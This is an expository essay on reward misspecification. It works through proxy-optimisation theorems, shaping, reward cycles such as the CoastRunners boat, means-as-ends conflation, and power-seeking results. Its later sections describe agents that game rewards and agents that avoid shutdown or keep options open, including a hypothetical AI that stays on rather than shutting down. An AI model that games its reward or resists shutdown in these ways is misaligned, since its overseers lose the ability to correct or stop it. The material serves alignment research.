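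Adding attributes to the proxy helps in this example. If the proxy is the sum of J of the four attributes, the system raises each of them to 10/√J, and the true reward ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Adding diversity to the proxy would recover more than half of the lost value, but the system would still reduce well-being to zero.

### When the loss has no limit

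In the recommender example, no attribute can fall below zero, which protects the designer. Theorem 2 concerns what happens when the lower bounds are lower. The recommender example is poorly suited to showing this because its constraint squares the attributes, so an attribute at −3 uses as many resources as one at 3, which violates the model's assumption about C. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example that avoids this problem. It has two attributes, x for happiness and y for beauty. The true reward is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone.

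With both lower bounds at zero, the best feasible state has x and y at about 3.32 each, for a true reward of 6.64. The robot that maximises x goes to y = 0 and x = 4.25, for a true reward of 4.25. Lowering the bound on y to −1 reduces the robot's true reward to 3.29. With a bound of −10 it is −5.7, and with a bound of −100 it is −95.7. However low y goes, x cannot exceed 4.32, because 2ˣ alone would then exceed 20. The robot still gives up a large amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, because the proxy gives no weight to beauty.

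Theorem 2 identifies the problems in which this happens for every incomplete proxy. Let u be any level of true reward, however low, and let k be any attribute that a proxy omits. In these problems, there is always a threshold such that, if the lower bound of k is below it, optimising the proxy eventually takes the true reward down to u or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and r(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition does not involve the lower bounds, which enter the theorem through the threshold.

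The main half of the proof starts with the set of all states that are worth at least u and respect both the constraint and the lower bounds of the attributes other than k. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. Slightly reducing attribute k from that state and slightly increasing an included attribute, as in the proof of Theorem 1, raises the proxy score above that of every state in the set, so the new state must be worth less than u. If the lower bound of k permits this step, only states worth less than u have the highest proxy scores, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy ends up among them.

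Another of Neth's examples shows what can happen without compactness. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, and this rate never gets worse. If the lower bound of x is b, the robot ends at a true reward of 10 − b, so lowering b improves the outcome. The set of states worth at least 4 is not compact here because it is unbounded, containing (−96, 50) and points ever further out in the same direction. The good outcome depends on the choice of proxy, however. If the proxy is x and the lower bound of y is −100, the true reward ends at −95.

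Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition for compactness that is easier to interpret, based on what they call an attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the true reward gained per extra unit of resource used on that attribute. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, provided that r and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that each extra unit of an attribute always requires at least some fixed positive amount of resource. Diminishing returns of this kind are common; for example, a viewer gains less from a tenth hour of video a day than from the first.

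The lower bounds connect the model to the size of the state space, because how low an attribute can go depends partly on what the robot can do. A recommender that can only reorder posts cannot harm a community as much as one that can also write them. In Neth's example, a robot that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 raises the true reward from 4 to 4.25 when y cannot go below zero. If the robot can also push y down to −1, the true reward falls from 4 to 3.29 under the same proxy. The new option turns a small gain into a loss, as the ability to take parcels down did in the warehouse.

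A penalty has the opposite effect, because it works like raising the lower bound. Suppose the designer heavily penalises any state in which y is below 1. The robot then chooses y = 1 and x = 4.17, for a true reward of 5.17. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, because the new optimum is at the edge of what the penalty allows. Raising the threshold to 3 gives a true reward of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But the designer must be able to measure y to enforce a threshold, and when there are many attributes, each one without a threshold still goes to its minimum.

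### Neth's objections and two other conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but objects that compactness doesn't explain when proxies fail. The first objection is that compactness is too weak. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a robot that starts at (2, 2) makes the world slightly better, because y cannot fall below zero, while a robot that starts at (3, 3) lowers the true reward from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Theorem 2 implies that a proxy would do harm if some lower bound were low enough, but real lower bounds may not be that low.

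Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every true reward that is bounded below. If every state is worth at least some number u, the set in the theorem contains every state that satisfies the constraint. That set stretches to minus infinity, so it is not compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The robot still makes the same mistake, moving from (3, 3) to a state that the designer likes less, but the theorem no longer applies.

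The theorem can be partly defended. It concludes that losses have no limit, which could never be true of a reward with a minimum, so the question Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked already excludes such rewards. But Neth's example shows that theirs is the wrong question for a designer who just wants to know whether optimising a proxy will make things worse. That depends on how the designer ranks states, and two rewards that rank all states identically can differ in whether they satisfy compactness.

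Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true reward has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the robot pushes all omitted attributes to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never ends in a best state. The condition depends only on which states are best, and Neth supports it with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing a fixed budget, a good agreement would be unlikely to give nothing to everyone absent from the negotiation.

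Minimal Balance can fail even when compactness holds. If the constraint becomes 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, x uses eight times as many resources as before. With a true reward of x + 2y and lower bounds at zero, the best state has x = 0 and y = 3.58, because x uses too many resources to be worth increasing. A proxy that omits x leads the robot to the same state, so the omission does no harm.

A robot that falls short of the best state may still be better than no robot, so the stronger condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the starting point. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance distinguishes the two starting points in the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state with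 y = 0 is worth 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

Neth gives the everyday example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications. At first this improves its research. Then its members start splitting their work into many similar papers, and the significance of each paper falls. Actual Balance holds if publishing any number of papers with no significance would be worse than what the department does now. This condition still allows for some decline in significance.

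Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but a loss can also occur without it. In the recommender example, the chronological feed has a true reward of 16. A state with no well-being and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a true reward of 17.3, as does a state with no diversity and the other three at 5.77, so neither attribute satisfies the condition. The robot still lowers the true reward to 14.1 because it reduces both attributes to zero. A loss is guaranteed under the weaker condition that every feasible state with all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds is worse than the starting state.

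More resources can also make Actual Balance fail. Replace the 20 in Neth's constraint with 200, and start again at (3, 3). The robot that maximises x now reaches 7.64, so the true reward rises from 6 to 7.64 even though y falls to zero. The true reward of the best feasible state increases much more, from 6.64 to 13.3. The actual proxy loss, measured from the starting point, therefore falls from 1.75 to −1.64, while the ideal proxy loss, measured from the best feasible state, grows from 2.4 to 5.65. Extra x can make up for lost y here because the true reward is their sum. If it were their product, no amount of x could compensate for having no y, and the robot would always end with a true reward of zero. Whether a more capable robot does more harm with an incomplete proxy therefore depends on how far it can lower the omitted attributes and whether gains elsewhere can compensate.

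Neth points out that the ideal proxy loss is also the most a designer should give up to find out the true reward. In the original example, a designer should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 units of reward to learn to optimise x + y instead of x.

Theorem 1 also covers proxies that are not part of the true reward. Its proof requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it includes, but doesn't use the true reward. Suppose the designer cares only about x, and chooses y as the proxy because the two have usually gone together, as step counts and health do. If x and y compete for the same resources, the robot drives x to its minimum. The past correlation doesn't prevent this, because it arose when nobody was sacrificing one for the other.

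Neth acknowledges that the conditions concern only the final state, not how quickly the robot gets there, so a proxy may be useful for a long time before it does harm. The model also leaves out uncertainty and assumes that the robot causes all changes. In practice, other forces may keep an omitted attribute away from its minimum, although Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, such as revising the proxy as the world changes, are ways of limiting optimisation.

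### Including every attribute is not enough

The natural remedy for an incomplete proxy is to include every attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what could still go wrong if the designer managed this. They study "tradeoff proxies", which are continuous and increase with every attribute that increases the true reward. Such a proxy can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. The shelving and sweeping robot's proxy was of this kind, because any positive weight w on sweeping still rewarded both tasks.

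They assume that the set of feasible combinations of attributes is bounded, and they look at its Pareto frontier, the combinations from which no attribute can go up unless another goes down. A robot with a tradeoff proxy always ends on the frontier, since from anywhere else it could raise the proxy by raising some attribute without lowering the others. This guarantee rules out pure waste, such as destroying diversity without getting anything in return.

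The guarantee goes no further, because the robot may end up anywhere on the frontier. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it increasingly hard eventually brings the expected true reward to η or below, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. They prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true reward of η or less.

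In the harder half of the proof, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct a proxy that is highest there. With two attributes, the combinations at least as good as the chosen point in both respects form a quadrant with that point at its corner. The quadrant touches the feasible set only at this corner, since otherwise the point would not be on the frontier. This leaves room for a curve that passes through the corner and bends closely around the quadrant without touching the feasible set anywhere else. They define the proxy as an increasing function that is constant along this curve. Every other feasible combination lies on the lower side of the curve, so the chosen point is the unique best one. Cross and colleagues use the same construction for any number of attributes.

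Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Expensive ingredients mean fewer but better meals. Every way of spending the budget without waste is on the frontier, including serving as many meals as possible with satisfaction at its lowest. By the theorem, some proxy that always rewards higher satisfaction, other things being equal, still has this extreme as its optimum, because it gives satisfaction too little weight to ever justify serving fewer meals.

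The recommender example shows how weak the guarantee can be. With lower bounds at zero, its frontier consists of all combinations of attribute values whose squares add up to 100. One of these has revenue and quality at 7.07 and the other two attributes at zero, so some proxy that includes all four attributes leads to the same state as the proxy that omitted two. Another four-attribute proxy leads to revenue of 10 and zero for everything else, for a true reward of 10, which is lower than the two-attribute proxy achieves.

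The outcome here is worth at least 10, although the worst feasible state is worth 0. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape. The set must contain a combination that is better in some respects and worse in others than every other combination. The corner of a suitably tilted rhombus has this property, but they describe such cases as "not terribly natural".

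These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but not that designers are likely to choose them. Suppose the recommender's proxy is a weighted sum of all four attributes that gives revenue too much weight. The true reward at the proxy's optimum is 20 with the correct weights, 18.9 if revenue counts twice as much as each of the others, 12.8 if it counts ten times as much, and 10.3 if it counts a hundred times as much. In this example, a designer who gets the weights roughly right loses little, and only a very large error comes near the worst case.

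Estimating the probability of such errors requires a probability distribution over the proxies that a designer or a training process might produce. Cross and colleagues consider making simpler functions more probable, since neural networks seem to be biased towards them. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and they point out that the choice of language can make any particular proxy's probability arbitrarily large or small.

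## Rewards that are best collected for ever

In the models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, of Neth, and of Cross and colleagues, a robot pushes the world towards some final state, and the harm depends on that state. When rewards arrive step by step, a proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something the agent can repeat, as it did in the warehouse. Whether endless repetition is optimal depends on the reward for each repetition, the time it takes, the reward for finishing the task, and the discount factor γ.

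### When a cycle beats finishing

Suppose an agent can finish its task immediately for a single reward G, after which nothing more happens. It can instead go round a cycle that takes k steps, pays x at the start of each lap and returns it to the same state. Cycling for ever is worth

x + γᵏx + γ²ᵏx + … = x / (1 − γᵏ),

which is more than G when γᵏ > 1 − x/G. However small x is and however large G is, some value of γ below 1 satisfies this condition. The table gives the value that γ must exceed.

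| Reward per lap, as a share of G | One-step cycle | Ten-step cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9895 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9990 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

The same condition determines whether a single lap is worthwhile. An agent that goes round once and then finishes gets x + γᵏG, which is more than G exactly when γᵏ > 1 − x/G. After the lap it faces the same choice from the same state, so an agent that prefers one more lap to finishing now will keep going round for ever.

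If the agent has a deadline and can observe that 1,000 steps remain, its best policy is to cycle until it has just enough steps left to finish the task. A designer who checked only whether the agent finished would find nothing wrong.

If finishing leads to a steady reward of y per step instead of nothing, the one-off reward G matters less and less as γ approaches 1. The better choice then depends on whether the cycle's average reward per step, x/k, is greater than y. For an agent that maximises average reward, the choice depends only on this comparison.

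Lowering γ reduces the value of collecting small rewards for ever, but it also reduces the value of a goal that takes time to reach. Suppose G is 100, the agent can earn 1 at every step by staying where it is, and the goal is 10 steps away. Finishing is then optimal only if γ is between about 0.72 and 0.989. Above that range, the endless small rewards are worth more than the goal, and below it, the goal's reward is discounted too heavily. If the goal is 50 steps away, staying put is optimal for every γ.

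### A bicycle and a boat

In an early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A reward for arriving would have been too rare to learn from, so they also rewarded progress, a practice called reward shaping. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

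Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle moving along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth gives a total of 1 each time. Without discounting, repeating this for ever gives more total reward than any finite reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor γ, a bicycle next to the goal can take the 100 or turn round and collect −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, which is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). Turning round is better when γ is above about 0.995.

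Another example is a football-playing robot whose designer adds a reward for getting the ball. Parr's university lecture *Shaping* (2024) describes how such a robot "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly without ever trying to score.

The best-known case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The targets reappear after a while, and the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three of them, timing each pass to hit them just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score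 was 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, but the OpenAI team had not added the targets. They used the game's own score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat and the bicycle show that trained agents find such cycles, and that a cycle can yield more reward than completing the task. Neither case shows that the agent's policy was optimal under its reward.

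### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent therefore gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. The theorem is that adding such a bonus to a reward function never changes which policies are optimal.

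To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any endless path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each term with a plus sign cancels the next term with a minus sign, leaving only the first potential. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, whether the policy goes to the goal or round in circles. This also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

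Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. In Klassen's example, the corrected bonus adds 3 for each step forward and subtracts 3 for each step back. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2, just as it did before the designer added a bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have this form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as Klassen's flawed bonus is when γ is 0.9.

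The best potential is the value function V*, which gives the return an optimal policy would get from each state. Klassen notes that with Φ = V*, the optimal return under the new reward is zero from every state, which makes learning easy. A poor choice of Φ can slow learning and waste exploration, but Parr points out that the damage is limited because the bonus doesn't change the optimal policy. Parr also reports a later finding that adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ.

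According to Parr, the theorem changed how everybody does shaping, although people sometimes leave out the γ. Without it, the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and its discounted sum is −Φ(s₀) plus a weighted average of the potentials of all later states. An agent then gains by staying where the potential is high. But however close γ is to 1, it can gain at most the difference between the highest and lowest potentials, which is 9 in Klassen's example. The total from the original bonus for riding forward can grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

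The theorem guarantees only that the bonus leaves the original reward's optimal policies unchanged. If that reward is a flawed proxy, its bad optimal policies remain optimal. No potential could have fixed the CoastRunners agent's incentives, because the targets were part of the score. When episodes end, the last state's potential is not discounted to zero. If an agent can stop in states with different potentials, the bonuses therefore favour stopping where the potential is highest, so the designer must give all end states a potential of zero. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state with probability 1.

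### Giving slight credit to a means

Many proxies reward things that people want only as a way of getting something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) introduce this flaw with the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The person may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to be healthy. They show that a proxy with this flaw can lead to the worst possible policy, even when the reward for the means is small.

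The environment has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the means, and a large number M at the end. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the means always takes it to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state. It can stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely.

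Let M be 20, and let the proxy equal the true reward except at the means, where it pays M/20 = 1 instead of −1. An agent that always moves takes 1/ε + 2 steps per lap on average. Each lap earns 20 − 1 = 19 under the true reward and 20 + 1 = 21 under the proxy. With ε = 0.01 a lap takes 102 steps, which gives these averages:

| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average proxy reward per step |
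|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Staying at the means gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, so it is optimal under the proxy when a lap takes more than 21 steps on average, which happens when ε is below 1/19 (about 0.053). At ε = 0.1, a lap takes only 12 steps on average and always moving gives a proxy reward of 1.75 per step, so the proxy does no harm. Below the threshold, the agent's true reward averages −1, the lowest any policy can get.

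Staying at the means would be optimal even with a much smaller credit. If the proxy gives a reward of b there, the condition is b > εM/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the threshold is 0.198, or about 1% of the reward for reaching the end.

Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of error by how far the proxy has moved from the reward towards the value function. Because they use average reward, V*(s) is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average when the agent starts from s and acts optimally. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a shift and a change of scale, it equals (1 − β)r + βV*, where 0 < β ≤ 1. In the example with ε = 0.01, the proxy that gives a reward of M/20 has a degree of about 0.10, and any degree above about 0.061 makes staying at the means optimal.

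According to Theorem 1, no positive degree of conflation is safe in this environment. For any minimum degree β* > 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average reward of −1. The proof uses M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3, which are stricter conditions than necessary. For β* = 0.1, it requires M to be over 900, although M = 20 is enough when ε is 0.01.

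This can also be seen in the polytope of achievable policies, a triangle whose corners are the three policies in the table, plotted by the share of time they spend in each state. When ε is small, no policy visits the end often, so the triangle is very flat. One long side runs from always moving to staying at the means, and the true reward, drawn as an arrow, is almost at right angles to that side. Tilting the arrow slightly towards the means therefore changes which policy is best.

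### How learned rewards come to pay for means

A designer may reward a means deliberately, as with the bicycle. Marklund and colleagues show that learning a reward from people's choices can do the same by accident. Suppose people compare two short stretches of behaviour and are more likely to choose the one with the higher total when the rewards received during the stretch are added to the value of the state it ends in. This is sensible, because a stretch that ends one step from success is promising. But the standard learning method assumes that people consider only the rewards received during the stretch.

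Theorem 2 covers the case in which each stretch is a single step, both stretches in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1. This happens because the reward in the shared starting state cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the difference in value between the two next states, which the learning method treats as a difference in reward.

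Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state environment. The policy that is optimal under this reward has a true average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. Reaching the end is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the learned reward fails in nearly every case where the end is worth reaching. With M = 20, the learned reward is 18.6 higher at the means than in the common state and only a further 1.2 higher at the end, so an agent has little reason to give up 18.6 per step for the extra 1.2.

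The value function is also the ideal potential for shaping, and using it this way can make learning easy. The agent receives reward when value rises and loses it when value falls, so no cycle produces a net gain. If the designer instead uses the value function directly as a reward, the agent collects that reward again at every step it spends in a valuable state, and the resulting optimal policy can be worthless.

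A related approach rewards each action by its advantage, which is its value minus that of the best available action. The best action scores zero and all others score less, so no cycle can have a positive total reward, and optimal policies stay optimal. Marklund and colleagues cite an experimental study by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. This may be because small errors can give some cycle a slightly positive total reward, which is enough to make repeating it forever optimal when γ is close to 1.

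Theorem 2 is an idealisation. When people compare longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, although Marklund and colleagues still expect severe misalignment. They also expect that real learned rewards will seldom fit their definition of conflation exactly. Their Theorem 1 concerns only the three-state environment, and they leave a general theorem to future work. What they offer for other environments is two properties that should make them vulnerable:

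- Some states offer high reward but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

They cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* as evidence from trained agents. In that paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them access to the score. The reward was a neural network fitted to an annotator's choices between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In seven of the nine games, the method beat an agent that only imitated human players, and in two games it outperformed humans.

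Some of the learned rewards had the flaw that Marklund and colleagues describe. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which it can do only once. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note that in a video of this run the learned reward is high while the agent climbs. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward but scoring no points. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the network also rewarded nearly catching the suspect, a fault that Marklund and colleagues treat as different.

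The Atari experiments are better evidence for the cycle than for the explanation. In most of them, the annotator was a program that compared clips by game score and did not anticipate anything. But the network had to match only the total reward of each clip, so it could have assigned reward to frames that came shortly before the points. Ibarz and colleagues found that this behaviour persisted only when they stopped collecting new comparisons.

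Marklund and colleagues give two hypothetical examples outside games. In the first, an AI therapist treats obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward function learned from professionals' transcripts might reward the AI for each short success. The reward stops when a cured patient leaves, so the AI's best policy could be to repeat the first exercise for ever. In the second example, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward function partly rewards steps towards shutting down. The system can then collect more reward by staying on and repeating those steps than by shutting down.

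### Checking for ever

Even a goal that an agent can achieve only once may keep it working for ever, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a million paperclips, and it has made them. It may have miscounted, or its sensors may be faulty, so a reasonable agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. It can always gain something by counting again or making a few spares, and if nothing else in its reward competes with this, the optimal policy is to keep doing so for ever.

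Suppose success gives a reward of 1, the initial probability of failure is 1%, and each check halves the remaining probability of failure. The first check adds 0.005 to expected reward, the second adds 0.0025, and so on. Because every check adds something, the agent keeps checking indefinitely, even though all the checks together add only 0.01.

A small penalty per check ends the process. If the penalty is one millionth, the agent makes 13 checks and stops, because the fourteenth would add only 0.0000006. A penalty a thousand times smaller raises the number to just 23. But the number of checks depends on how quickly doubt shrinks. If the probability of failure after n checks is 1% divided by n + 1, the agent makes about 100 checks with the larger penalty and over 3,000 with the smaller one.

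The penalty must also apply specifically to checking. A penalty on every time step makes no difference if the agent would incur it while idle too, unless the agent can end the episode. And the proxy must count the resources that checks use. If checks consume electricity that the agent's reward doesn't count, that consumption doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

Discounting helps only when checking delays the reward. Suppose the agent receives its reward when it declares the task finished. Another check is then worthwhile only if the increased chance of success outweighs the loss from delay. With γ = 0.99, the agent does not check at all, because a check would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.5% but lower the value of success by 1%. With γ = 0.999, it checks three times.

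Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward at every step while a million paperclips exist. Checking then doesn't delay any reward, and the only alternative is to stand idle. Discounting shrinks the benefit of later checks, but it remains positive, so the agent keeps checking at any γ above zero.

Bostrom's premise that the agent never becomes certain applies to an ideal reasoner, but a program that stores its probability of success as a 64-bit floating-point number would round it to exactly 1 after about 48 of these halvings. The program would then stop because of this rounding error. If it stored the probability of failure instead, it would continue for much longer.

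### Keeping options open

In all these examples the designer's reward happens to favour carrying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies do across reward functions in general, with the environment held fixed.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a single state where it must stay for ever, or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three such states. The agent maximises average reward, so only the reward in its end state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The left-hand state gets the highest reward in six of these, so going right is optimal in the other 18. With 1,000 end states on the right, going right is optimal in 1,000 of every 1,001 assignments.

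Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking a reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting the shuffled versions that favour each choice. In the main step of their proof, they take any version that makes going left strictly better and swap the rewards of the left-hand state and one of the right-hand states, which makes going right strictly better. Different versions remain different after the swap, so at least as many versions favour right as favour left.

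One of their results holds for every discount factor γ. Suppose the futures available after action A include a copy of all those available after action B, with some states swapped, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking A or B. Then, for any reward function, A is optimal for at least as many shuffled versions as B is. Such exact copies are rare, because every intermediate step has to match.

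The result for average reward has weaker requirements. It depends only on the long-run patterns the agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle, and not on how the agent gets there. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns, then for most reward functions the optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues proved this for average reward, which corresponds to the limit as γ approaches 1, and left the case of γ close to but below 1 to future work.

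Having more options is an advantage only when the agent gives weight to later rewards. At γ = 0 the agent at the fork compares only the rewards of the next state on each side, so if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power in a dead end is 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

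The theorem is relevant to endless behaviour because finishing a task often means entering a state the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues use the game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. For most reward functions on the game's states, including ones unrelated to its score, an average-reward agent avoids being caught. They argue by the same reasoning that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

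Keeping options open is not a fault in itself. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it leaves fewer options. The theorem applies to both true and proxy rewards, so even an agent with an ideal reward may have good reasons to keep running.

The counting argument also can't be used as a forecast, because designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. A designer who wants an agent to stop can make the finished state give at least as much reward per step as anything else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may still be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful forms of power-seeking. The condition for stopping is demanding. If the finished state gives no reward, an average-reward agent will carry on for ever if it can reach even one cycle with a positive average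 reward. Each additional cycle it can reach is another that the proxy might mistakenly give a positive average.

The theorems also require a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, and enough symmetry for one set of options to contain an exact copy of another. They describe where average-reward agents tend to end up, but not every step they take to get there. An agent may pass through a state without staying there, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

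*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument beyond optimal policies to any decision rule whose choice can be redirected by changing a parameter, such as the reward function used in training. In one toy example, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. This rule does not maximise reward, yet five of its six settings lead to B. The result does not apply to a rule that always picks A, because that rule cannot be redirected. Whether training a neural network is redirectable in the required sense depends on the training process, and Turner has since expressed doubts about applying the original theorem to trained systems.

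## Why a proxy that is right almost everywhere can still fail

In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, the proxy was wrong about only one state, yet this made the worst policy optimal under the proxy. Whether a proxy is safe to optimise depends less on how many states it gets right than on how large its worst errors are and whether the agent can reach the states where they occur.

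### Small errors everywhere

Suppose r̂ differs from r by at most ε for every state and action. The entries of a policy's occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its returns under the two rewards differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be optimal under r and π̂ optimal under r̂. Then

J(π*; r) ≤ J(π*; r̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂; r̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂; r) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The outer steps swap one reward for the other, and the middle step holds because no policy beats π̂ under the proxy. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that maximum.

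A small error in the proxy can add up to a much larger loss over many steps. Suppose an agent can stay forever in a state with a true reward of 0.51 per step or in one with a true reward of 0.49, and the proxy assigns 0.50 to both. The proxy is off by only 0.01 in each state, but an agent that settles in the worse state loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

The bound does not depend on the number of states, so a proxy that is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere has the same guarantee with a billion states as with three. Such a proxy is hard to get. The warehouse proxy was exactly right except about re-shelving, where it was wrong by 1, so ε = 1 and the bound is 200. That bound is uninformative because the whole job is worth only 9.15.

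The loss comes only from undervaluing the truly best policy or overvaluing the chosen one, so underestimates are harmful only in states that the best policy visits, while an overestimate can be harmful in any state the agent can reach. If the warehouse proxy gave a collision a penalty of 5,000 instead of the true 1,000, a robot that can always avoid collisions would behave exactly as before.

Even large errors can be harmless if they cancel out. The shaping bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell can change individual rewards greatly without changing how policies rank. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically. These distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, where regret is the true return lost by not choosing the best policy.

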